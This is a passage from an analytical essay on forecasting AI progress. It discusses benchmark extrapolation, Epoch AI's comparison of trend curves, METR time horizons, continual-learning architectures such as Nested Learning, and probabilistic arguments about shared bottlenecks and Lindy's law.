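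Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, even after thorough tuning. They are more confident in qualitative conclusions, such as which of two designs works better as models grow.

A more flexible method can predict task scores better than a simple formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict a model's scores on a task during the last 80% of a training run. The network uses the scores from the first 20% and the probabilities the model assigned to individual pieces of validation text. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. The network also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of the results, and they contained 77.6%.

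Much of the improvement seems to come from the task's own history. On ten standard tests, the average error was about 3.6 points for the formula, 1.8 for the network, and 2.1 for a version of the network that received past scores but no information about loss. The formula did worse even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. However, it didn't get the early scores from the run it was predicting. These results give some support to forecasters who skip the loss and extend a measure of ability directly, but only limited support, because predicting the rest of a known training run is much easier than predicting models that nobody has designed yet.

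The formulas' errors were around four times as large on runs with different training text, model sizes and architectures as on repeats of familiar runs. One of the unfamiliar models combined the transformer's methods with those of an older kind of network. The neural predictor also beat the formulas on these runs, but it could first use data on how each new model was performing.

### What an average hides

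An index such as the ECI can still follow a straight line. Hu and colleagues point out that averages over many tasks can follow smooth curves while individual tasks behave very differently. If scores on 41 benchmarks each differ from their expected values by about 10 points, and the errors are independent, the average will typically be off by only $10/\sqrt{41}$, or 1.6 points. And if a breakthrough sharply raises the score on a different benchmark every month, the average rises steadily even though no single score does.

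The cancellation is much weaker if the misses have a shared cause. For $n$ benchmarks whose misses have a standard deviation of $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the average has

$$\text{standard deviation} = s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If the errors on different benchmarks have a correlation of 0.2, the typical error of the 41-benchmark average rises from 1.6 points to 4.7, and it would still be 4.5 with an unlimited number of benchmarks. A new training method that improves many abilities at once produces this kind of shared error, so an index can be smooth for years and still change pace abruptly.

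A smooth index is also weak evidence about any one task, since it could keep rising while the score that matters to a particular employer stays flat.

### Eight curves and four measures

To find out whether the pace of progress had changed, Epoch AI compared the predictions of eight curves in its study of April 2026. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and one built from WeirdML. Three of the curves consisted of straight lines, and the other five could accelerate smoothly. The most extreme was a hyperbola,

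$$y = a + \frac{b}{t_0 - t}$$

which rises without limit as the date $t$ approaches $t_0$.

A curve with more adjustable numbers can often get closer to past data just by following the noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. For the ECI, it started with models released up to June 2024, fitted each curve and predicted what came later. It then added the next model and repeated the process, as a forecaster would when updating a trend. The size of the misses was the root-mean-square error,

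$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{prediction}_i - \text{result}_i)^2}$$

Because the errors are squared, one miss of 10 points counts as much as four misses of 5. Epoch AI calculated errors for several horizons up to a year, but chose six months as the main one. A longer horizon would have been a harder test, with fewer results to check.

It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only record-setting models, or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The overall conclusions stayed the same. It tested the ranking of curves by removing individual results or short periods and checking whether a different curve then ranked first.

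Epoch AI got the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index by fitting one line to reasoning models, which improved faster, and another to all other models. However, several of the accelerating curves did about as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on an exact growth rate.

A single straight line did best on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a change in the trend.

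The study is good evidence that one straight line from 2023 onwards is wrong for the other three measures. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because within a few months developers started using more compute to answer questions, did more reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI calls the result a split between reasoning and non-reasoning models, but acknowledges that the division isn't clean.

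The winning description also benefits from hindsight. Nobody fitting curves in June 2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none had come out yet. Forecasters can use the two lines to describe the break and predict progress after it, but the lines would not have helped anyone predict the break itself.

### When did the pace change?

A forecaster would have needed some time to notice the break. Epoch AI publishes a 90% prediction interval around its line for non-reasoning models. In September 2024 the interval ran from about 127 to 138, and OpenAI's o1-mini fell inside it at 136.6. In December the upper limit was about 139, and o1 scored 142.7. The first clear warning therefore came three months after the first reasoning models. The delay would probably have been longer in practice, because Epoch AI fitted the line to data through February 2025, and a forecaster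 working at the time would have had fewer results and a wider interval.

The estimated date of the acceleration also depends on the metric. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, the same month that Ho and colleagues found. It dated a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. April was five months before the first reasoning model was released, so something else might already have sped up progress.

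Geometry offers another explanation. When a fit requires the old and new lines to meet, it can't show a sudden jump, so it has to start the steeper line earlier. On Epoch AI's later figures, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points higher in September 2024 and rose 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the two lines meet

$$\frac{4.7}{7.8} \approx 0.6 \text{ years}$$

earlier, in February 2024. A fit with connected lines would therefore tend to put the change in early 2024 even if nothing had happened until September. The acceleration is real on either account, but the April date is weak evidence that it began before reasoning models.

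METR's estimated doubling time fell from about seven months to about four because the later figure starts from 2023 instead of 2019 and uses revised tasks. On the old tasks, the estimate was 196 days for the period since 2019 and 165 days for the period since 2023. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the estimate since 2023 fell to 131 days. The estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because the three earliest models kept their old scores.

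The long-run estimate and the newest one differ by 65 days, of which 31 come from looking only at recent models and 34 from changing the tasks. About half of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from revising the measurement. The newer figure may well be more accurate, since the old task set had too few long tasks to measure strong models properly. But comparing the two headline numbers would wrongly suggest that progress suddenly sped up in January 2026.

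### Curves that agree on the past

Epoch AI's failure to choose between accelerating curves matters little for a six-month forecast but a great deal for a four-year one. Suppose an index rises from 140 to 168 in two years. A straight line puts it at 154 after one year, while three different accelerating curves with the same start and end points can all put it at 153.

| Curve | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
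|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 154 | 168 | 196 | 224 |
| Quadratic | 153 | 168 | 204 | 248 |
| Exponential | 153 | 168 | 205 | 255 |
| Hyperbola | 153 | 168 | 206 | 261 |

The data cover only the first two years, when the curves never differ by much more than one point. That is less than the uncertainty in a single model's ECI score. Four years later they differ by up to 37 points, or more than two and a half years of progress at 14 points a year. In year 15 the hyperbola reaches infinity and the straight line reaches 350.

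The algebra for the quadratic shows why the gap grows so fast. It differs from the straight line by

$$t(t-2)$$

which is zero at both ends of the data and $-1$ in the middle. The difference is only 1.25 points six months after the data end, but it is 8 points after two years and 24 after four. Epoch AI's main test looked six months ahead, where a gap this small is hard to distinguish from ordinary scatter. Passing that test therefore says very little about which curve to trust for 2030. More data would help, though only if the cause of progress stayed the same. After a break such as the one in 2024, a forecaster has to start again with a short record.

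A straight line that fits past data well remains a reasonable default for forecasting the next year or so, but using it for a much longer forecast also requires an argument about what drives progress.

### Tasks that models cannot yet do

Trends are least useful for tasks on which every model scores zero. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation often works for tasks AI can already do a little, but badly underestimates progress on tasks it cannot yet do at all.

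Erdil's main evidence is a table of important things AI could do, published by the AI researcher Andrew Ng in 2016. The table omits programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions, all of which had become central to AI by 2025. Economists had made similar mistakes. In 2013, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do a task only if a programmer could write down rules for every situation. When machine learning overturned that assumption, others began to describe AI as a tool for making predictions, just before models that could generate text and images became widespread.

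The index formula shows why a trend gives so little warning. On a benchmark with the steep slope of 0.21, a model 40 points below the benchmark's difficulty should score about 0.02%, and one 20 points below should score about 1.5%. On a 100-question test, the first would almost certainly get nothing right, and the second would often get only one or two. At 14 points a year, however, the second model is less than a year and a half behind one that would score 50%.

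A score of zero also doesn't indicate how hard a benchmark is. Suppose the best model has an ECI of 174 and fails every question on two new tests, one with a difficulty of 210 and the other 260. If the trend continues, models will reach 50% on the first in about two and a half years and on the second in about six, even though today's results on the two tests are identical.

For such tasks, Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain. The brain proves that a certain amount of compute and data is enough, if the learning algorithm is good enough. By Erdil's estimates, developers already have as much computing power as a brain uses, and on most tasks as much data as a person learns from, so what they lack is the algorithm. Evolution found one, and physical limits suggest that it used at most $10^{45}$ operations to do so. Erdil puts the compute used for AI so far at between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$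 operations and expects that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If each tenfold increase up to $10^{45}$ is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, the chance of finding a good enough algorithm by then is

$$\frac{3}{45-30} = 20\%$$

or about 16% from the lower starting point. Erdil halves the 20% to allow for errors in the model, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Erdil thinks the true chance is considerably higher, because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more compute.

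This approach at least produces an estimate where a trend line has no data. But the estimate comes mostly from the assumption that every tenfold increase is equally likely to succeed, which nothing in the history of AI confirms. Erdil's best-known example of such reasoning, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, can't be checked yet. The examples of failed extrapolation are more convincing, and show that what AI can do now is a bad guide to what it will do in ten years, even if nobody has found a reliable replacement.

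### Is scaling reaching its limits?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that assesses the field every five years, published its third report on 10 November 2026. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel concluded that scaling had driven the main advances in generative AI over the past five years but was "running into data and compute constraints". The panel thinks the frontier is shifting towards reasoning and the compute that models use while answering. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel considers new, high-quality data scarce and the compute behind leading models too expensive, and that it expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

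Smith reports that the panel also called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and said that, if that pace continues, the next five should be just as surprising, so the panel doesn't seem to mean that AI progress is already slowing. If it does, Claude Fable 5.2, released the day before with an ECI well above the trend, is evidence against its claim.

The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to pretraining, since gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning could keep the ECI rising anyway. But these newer methods also need compute, so they don't remove the limit on it. That limit is tightening only gradually. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. They found some signs of a further slowdown, but these weren't statistically significant and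 could reflect a gap between generations of chips.

The ECI offers little evidence on whether gains from pretraining have slowed since early 2025. GPT-4.5, the last model in Epoch AI's non-reasoning trend, scored about two points above the trend line, so the trend showed no sign of flattening by then. Epoch AI treats every later model as a reasoning model, and those models' scores reflect both pretraining and everything developers added afterwards.

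## Could one architectural advance remove several bottlenecks at once?

Nearly all the models behind these trends stop learning when training ends, because developers then leave their parameters (weights) fixed. This is still the normal arrangement as of November 2026, according to *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers think fixed weights explain several of AI's weaknesses.

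1. Current models have several specific weaknesses that hold back further progress.
2. Some of these weaknesses have the same cause in the architecture, most likely the fixed weights.
3. One change to that cause would therefore relieve several weaknesses together.
4. Forecasts that treat the weaknesses as separate hurdles misjudge the chance that all of them fall by a given date.

### Five weaknesses

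The first weakness is that models don't learn from use. Someone who corrects a model's mistake today will have to correct it again tomorrow, unless the software saved a note.

Poor long-term memory follows from this. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 essay, points out that models already have two excellent forms of memory. Their weights hold more facts than anyone could learn in several lifetimes, and their context window, the text a model can consider at once, may hold a 300-page book word for word. But nothing passes from the window to the weights, so whatever the model works out during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep old memories but can't form new ones.

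Models are also poor at learning lasting skills from a few examples. Within a conversation they can often pick up a new notation or writing style from a handful of cases. Training makes such a skill permanent, but usually takes far more data.

The fourth problem is the amount of computation that long context requires. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A million tokens require about 61 times as many comparisons as 128,000. A model that could store a text's content in its weights wouldn't need to keep the whole text in its context.

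The last and most disputed weakness is trouble with many new ideas that build on one another. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines developers removing all linear algebra from a model's training data, then putting several textbooks on the subject in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't build on what the books contain. To understand eigenvectors, it would first have to understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many such steps the model can take, and it starts the next token with the same weights. A student's brain, by contrast, changes over weeks of study, so that sentences that were once gibberish start to make sense.

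A commenter replied that a model can write down an explanation and read it back, so the results of its last layers do reach its first layers. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that it can use easily. Byrnes answered that these notes are only more pages of textbook, which the model still has to understand from scratch at every token. Nobody has tested this. Byrnes gives a good reason to expect this kind of learning to be inefficient, but given the commenter's point, it is hard to call it impossible.

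| Weakness | How fixed weights could cause it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No learning from use | Nothing that happens in use changes the weights | Still normal |
| Poor long-term memory | New information stays outside the model | Notes, memory files and search help a good deal |
| Few lasting skills from few examples | The model loses what it learned quickly in context | Good within a conversation, weak beyond it |
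| Cost of long context | The model must keep in view what it can't absorb | Windows exceed a million tokens, and some models use cheaper attention |
| Trouble with many new, connected ideas | Every token starts from the same old concepts | Disputed |

### Adding a part or starting again

People who accept the argument disagree about how much of today's AI would survive the change. The overhang essay assumes most of it would. An overhang is ability that goes unused because one part is missing. If a model could keep what it learns in context, its knowledge and programming skill would immediately become more valuable, because it could apply them to a company's own code and procedures. The essay adds that this depends on the new methods working at large scale and no other major obstacle appearing.

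*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that language models lack an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that no amount of further training will give it to them. The argument draws on the human brain, whose cortex consists of about 100 million similar units that Byrnes thinks all run more or less the same learning algorithm. Evolution changed the brain's design little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet that design was enough for humans to invent farming, science and rockets. A person can also learn to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours, without anyone setting up a research project. Byrnes expects AI built on the same principle to replace language models and to learn robotics, industrial design or anything else in the same way, so most of today's separate problems would not need separate solutions.

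This is the most extreme form of the shared-cause argument, and Byrnes extends it to computing power, suggesting that training such a system from scratch might take about one gaming graphics card. Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would need 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in the AI 2027 scenario. These estimates depend largely on Byrnes's own interpretation of what the brain computes.

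One objection is that if such an algorithm existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely go undiscovered for long, but gives a few that did, such as wheels on suitcases. A critic commenting on *Foom and Doom 1* on the Alignment Forum objects that an algorithm with a simple core can still take years to get working. A 30-page guide could explain much of how language models work, yet they took years of research. The critic adds that developers might combine the new method with language models, which would make the change more gradual.

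The brain is also an imperfect example of a single fix. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, explains that the brain has more than one learning system: the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, and the neocortex learns slowly. The brain proves that one system can have all the abilities that models lack, but models could still lack them for several different reasons.

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis predicts that language models will become very useful tools but never AGI, because they can't stay on target once a task goes beyond the patterns they memorised. Ruthenis still thinks that few insights are missing, perhaps 5 to 15 years' worth, and that the decisive one could be anything from "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture" to a completely new approach.

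Some of the pessimism in this view has held up poorly. Ruthenis doubted that longer reasoning would lead to mathematics being solved, and wrote that if it did, the other predictions might be wrong too. By late 2026, the AI results listed in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), included a proof of blow-up in the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The best models' 50% time horizon had also passed 16 hours.

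*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* (2025), a later essay with the same outlook, had already allowed for such results. It argues that models could automate formal mathematics without new ideas, by drawing on a huge stock of known tricks. It gives an 80% probability to a future in which language models neither become AGI nor automate their own improvement, though they may still greatly speed up research. This makes the view harder to refute, because almost any success short of full automation is consistent with it.

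But the claim that the bottlenecks share a cause doesn't depend on language models being weak. If they can prove major theorems but can't retain yesterday's work, adding a memory might achieve more than it would have in 2025.

### Nested Learning

The best-known attempt at such a change comes from Google. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Its trial design, Hope, can be built up in four steps.

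1. **Sort the parts of a model by how often they change.** In a transformer, attention, the part that relates each token to earlier ones, adapts to every new token but keeps nothing once the text is gone. The feedforward blocks, which store knowledge from training, never change in use. Nothing lies between these extremes.
2. **Add a memory that learns while the model reads.** Google's earlier Titans design has a small network that learns to link a key, which works as a cue, to a value, the content to recall. If the memory returns the wrong value for a key, its weights change in proportion to the error, so surprising information leaves a bigger mark.
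3. **Let the memory change how it learns.** In Titans, training settles how the model forms keys and values and how it controls the speed of learning and forgetting. Hope replaces these fixed rules with further memories, which also update as the model reads.
4. **Use several speeds.** Hope replaces the fixed feedforward blocks with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. If three blocks updated every 16, 256 and 4,096 tokens, then over 4,096 tokens they would change 256 times, 16 times and once. The fast block picks up recent details, while the slow one protects older knowledge.

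For the simplest kind of memory, a single matrix $M$, the second step looks like this:

$$M_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)M - \eta\,(Mk - v)\,k^{\top}$$

Here $k$ is the key, $v$ the correct value, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\alpha$ the share of the old memory that fades. Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, the key is 1, the correct value is 10, the learning rate is 0.5 and nothing fades. The first exposure moves the memory to 5 and the second to 7.5. The second change is half as large because the information is less surprising.

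*Nested Learning* (2025) removes the sharp division between training and use, as the argument requires, and reports promising results on language modelling, continual learning and reasoning over long texts. According to the overhang essay, the researchers tested one variant by having models learn Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little written material, one after the other. Models using ordinary in-context learning largely lost the first language after learning the second. With three levels of memory, the model kept nearly all the ability it had shown when learning one language alone. On BABILong, a test of combining facts scattered through a very long text, a version of the paper's Hope model trained for the task stayed above 90% at 10 million tokens.

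These results are the best support so far for the third premise, because similar memory methods helped with both forgetting and long context. Hope beat a standard transformer on general language tests, but transformers still did better at short-context recall and at finding a single fact hidden in a long text.

The experiments were also tiny. The largest Hope model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. By the usual approximation that takes

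$$6 \times (1.3 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{11} \approx 8 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}$$

or about 750 times less than Chinchilla used in 2022. The language experiment used a larger model, an existing Llama with 8 billion parameters whose feedforward blocks the researchers replaced before training it on another 15 billion tokens. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to add a memory to a finished model, but it's still far from the leading models. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the self-modifying part to images, found that the updates became unstable unless something limited their size.

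Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably made models "forget a little bit less". People still have to prepare the data, and Google didn't test whether Hope could pick up new skills in realistic settings. Asked whether the method was enough, Ali Behrouz, its lead author, said it might be but added, "I doubt that."

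### Do the weaknesses have one cause?

Fixed weights explain why models don't learn from use and account for much of their trouble with long-term memory. They are less directly linked to the other weaknesses. Long context takes a lot of compute because of the way attention compares tokens, and developers can reduce that compute without letting the weights change. The Qwen3.5 models that Fan and colleagues studied already mix full attention with linear attention, which needs compute only in proportion to the length of the text.

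Learning from few examples is also a separate problem. If developers let a model's weights change during use but kept today's training methods, the model might need thousands of examples for every lesson. A solution has to combine the speed of in-context learning, which is temporary, with the permanence of ordinary training, which is slow. Titans and Hope aim to do this, so results on how well they learn from few examples at larger scale would be more informative than another test of memory.

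Even the fixed weights may be more a choice by developers than a feature of the architecture. The traditional reason for them is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that large pretrained models suffer much less from this than the small networks of earlier research. Developers train a model in several stages on very different material, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the last. Transformer is less optimistic and mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. The argument from training stages is convincing for a few large updates that experts have prepared carefully, but weaker for thousands of small updates from users' conversations.

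If forgetting is manageable, developers keep weights fixed partly for practical reasons. Frequent updates are expensive, and a model updated after its safety tests may no longer behave as it did during them. Engineering and money could gradually remove some of these obstacles without a new architecture.

According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, models are still worst at cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next easier to learn. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns another one faster, and may then understand the old ones better. A model could update its weights continually without forgetting anything and still not learn this way.

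### Fixing the weaknesses one at a time

Developers already have several partial remedies. Models can save notes, then search and reread them later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that this will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 because newer models handle notes better, though some still bring up old notes where they don't belong. Developers can also attach small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, to a fixed model. A commenter on Byrnes's linear algebra argument points to work from February 2026 in which the company Sakana AI trained a network to produce such an adapter from a document almost immediately. Another method trains a model to answer without a document as it would have with the document in view.

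Combining these methods might be enough. A model could keep notes during the day, and its developer could train the useful ones into the weights overnight. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Transformer, expects further scaling to produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". Byrnes would deny that any of this is real continual learning, because the model doesn't build up new concepts as it goes, but that may not matter for many jobs. The commenter who debated Byrnes thinks AI could automate AI research without learning anything as deep as a new field of mathematics, because existing concepts in AI research still leave so much to try.

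In a more surprising example, Fan and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, its graded answers to math problems and a way to test changes, but blocked all ordinary training. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Smaller models from the same family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, either made no edits or broke themselves, so the ability seems to depend on size.

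The experiment shows that a model can usefully change its own weights without a design like Hope. The task was to fix a known fault, in which the model repeated itself or ran out of space before answering, so the experiment doesn't show a model learning a new subject. The model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. Every session started from the original weights, so gains didn't carry over from one session to the next.

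Past progress in algorithms also suggests gradual improvement. Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to the accumulation of many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Someone who expects a single fix can reply that efficiency is the wrong comparison, because it measures how little compute a model needs to reach a score that models could already reach. But if small fixes do keep reducing the weaknesses, the trends in the ECI and the time horizon already include their effects, so a forecaster shouldn't add a separate jump for "solving continual learning".

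### What would hold AI back next?

If a design like Hope works at full scale, the next problem might be the cost of running it. Companies now serve many users at once with a single copy of a model, but if the weights change for each user, they need many copies. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand users with fully separate versions would need 16 terabytes. Titans needs less storage per user because it changes only a small memory network, but in Hope almost all the weights can change. According to the overhang essay, the first uses are therefore likely to be where many people can share an update, such as at a company that pays for a model trained on its own documents.

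Control could be another problem. Liu warns that when several learning systems run side by side, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. A model that learns from its users can also learn falsehoods from them.

Byrnes doubts that a brain-like system already doing impressive work would meet a serious new obstacle on the way to superintelligence. He can't think of one that would hold up through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Language models reach a high level quickly by imitating human text, but improving them further is hard. A system that had to work everything out for itself would have overcome the main difficulties by the time it reached human level. Similarly, AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned by playing against itself, needed little extra work to get from skilled to superhuman play.

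That reasoning applies only to the kind of system Byrnes has in mind. It doesn't support the overhang argument, which is about adding a memory to a language model that learned by imitation. That model would still have whatever other limits come from learning that way.

### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose five bottlenecks stand between current models and some milestone, and each has a 50% chance of falling by a given date. If they are independent, the chance that all five fall is

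$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%$$

and the chance that none falls is also 3%.

Now suppose there is a 25% chance of an advance that removes all five, while each bottleneck still has a 50% chance overall. Without the advance, each must then fall with probability $q$, where

$$0.25 + 0.75q = 0.5$$

so $q$ is one third. The chances become

$$P(\text{all fall}) = 0.25 + 0.75 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^5 \approx 25\%$$

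$$P(\text{none falls}) = 0.75 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 10\%$$

The expected number of bottlenecks removed is 2.5 in both cases, but a shared cause makes the outcomes more spread out. The chance that two or three are removed drops from 63% to 37%. A shared cause therefore justifies a wider forecast range, with more probability on both very fast progress and very little progress.

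People who expect a single fix often notice only the first half of this. They can avoid the second half by arguing that the original 50% figures left out the shared advance. Each bottleneck's chance of being removed then rises to 62.5%, with a 27% chance that all are removed and a 2% chance that none are. But this forecast is more optimistic about every bottleneck, so it needs evidence beyond the fact that the bottlenecks are connected.

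The result also depends heavily on how many bottlenecks the advance would remove. In the next table, each bottleneck still has a 50% chance overall, and those the advance would not affect remain independent.

| Bottlenecks the advance would remove | All five fall | None falls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% |
| Two | 4% | 4% |
| Three | 7% | 6% |
| Four | 13% | 7% |
| All five | 25% | 10% |

There is good evidence that two of the five weaknesses, learning from use and long-term memory, have a common cause. Hope's results on long texts are some reason to add a third. If the advance removed only the first two, a forecaster who treated all five as independent would be almost right. An unreliable advance would also have a smaller effect. If it had only an 80% chance of removing each of the five, the chance that all five would be removed is 9%.

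### Forecasts that multiply hurdles

The best-known forecast of this type is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023). It sets out ten steps on the path to AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor.

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
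| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |
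| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Multiplying doesn't in itself assume that the steps are independent. For any three events,

$$P(A, B, C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, B)$$

holds exactly, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders presented their figures as conditional in this way. The difficulty is in estimating the later terms. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the common mistake the multiple-stage fallacy: people divide an event into many stages, give each a moderate probability and don't fully imagine a world in which the earlier stages have already happened. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate popular enough to survive the early stages was likely to survive the later ones for the same reason.

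The first three steps in the AI forecast could be linked in a similar way. Suppose half of the 60% chance for the algorithms comes from a new architecture that learns from few examples and runs cheaply. On that route the next two steps might have chances of 90% and 80%, while on the other route they stay at 40% and 16%. The first three steps together then have a probability of

$$0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.16 \approx 24\%$$

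instead of 4%, and the whole forecast rises from 0.4% to 2.4%. That is a sixfold increase, but the milestone still looks very unlikely, because the other seven steps multiply to about 10%.

Byrnes's version would change the forecast much more. If one algorithm could also run robots and needed few chips, the first five steps would require little more than finding it. With the 60% for the algorithm and all five derailment figures unchanged, the forecast would be about 23%. Most of the difference between 0.4% and 23% therefore depends on whether a new architecture would also remove the need for separate advances in robots, chips and power, and the experiments with Hope provide no evidence on that.

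## How soon a new architecture might come, and how it would change the trend

A new architecture could fix several weaknesses at once and still make no difference to a forecast for 2030, because it might not arrive until 2035, or might arrive in 2029 and take years to catch up with existing models. A forecaster therefore has to estimate when an advance will come, how much it will improve models and how abruptly it will change the trend.

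### Waiting for the next transformer

Alexander gets his 25% chance of a suitable paradigm within three to five years by applying Lindy's law to the time since the previous big advance. The 27% chance that scaling will stall by the end of 2028 comes from the same law.

Suppose we have no idea whether we are early or late in that wait, so the fraction of it already behind us is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If $t$ years have passed and $s$ remain, the fraction is $t/(t+s)$. The chance of having to wait at least $s$ more years is then

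$$P(\text{wait} \geq s) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

The transformer dates from 2017, so $t$ is 9. The formula gives 50% when $s$ is 9 and 75% when $s$ is 3, so the median wait is nine more years and the chance of an advance within three is 25%. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also counts from 2010, when modern deep learning began, and gets a median wait of 16 years and a 25% chance of an advance within about five. The 2017 date suits sceptics like the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in Alexander's account expects AGI to use deep learning but not language models. The 2010 date suits the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

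The 25% assumes that "nine more years" is the median wait. People often state Lindy's law in terms of the average instead, with the expected remaining life proportional to the present age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, derives the power law for this version. If the average further wait is nine years, the chance of waiting at least $s$ more years becomes $(t/(t+s))^2$, and the chance of an advance within three years rises to 44%. In Alexander's version, the average wait is infinite because a few waits are extremely long.

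*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) identifies a more basic problem with the derivation. The formula, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had applied to subjects ranging from Broadway plays to the human species, is correct for someone who comes across a process at a random moment and doesn't know its age. Once that person learns its age, the forecast depends on how long such processes usually last. Caves concludes that the formula is suitable only when a process has no identifiable time scale.

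In 1996, for example, Gott applied the rule to the Chicago White Sox, who hadn't won baseball's World Series since 1917. It gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming that each of the 30 major-league clubs had an equal chance every year gives 26%. (They won in 2005.)

AI also has a base rate for major advances, though a poor one. Alexander's list of landmarks includes three after 2010, or about one every five years. If such advances arrive at a steady rate, there is a 43% chance of another within three years. But the three differ greatly in importance, and Lindy's law gives very different estimates depending on which kind of advance the forecaster is predicting.

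| Last comparable advance | Years since, and median further wait | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer networks (1967) | 59 | 5% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 43% |
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 60% |

A forecaster who hasn't said how large an advance has to be can therefore get almost any answer between 5% and 60%.

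Alexander expects the next paradigm to come sooner than Lindy's law suggests. Good ideas get harder to find, but fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems will soon join them. This argument is plausible, but a constant pace is inconsistent with Lindy's law, under which the yearly chance of a transformer-sized advance falls from 10% now to 5% after another ten years without one. A steady rate of one advance every nine years gives a 28% chance of one within three years, close to Alexander's figure, but 89% within twenty years, compared with 69% under Lindy's law. For short forecasts, the choice of starting event matters much more than the choice of formula.

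### How much past advances were worth

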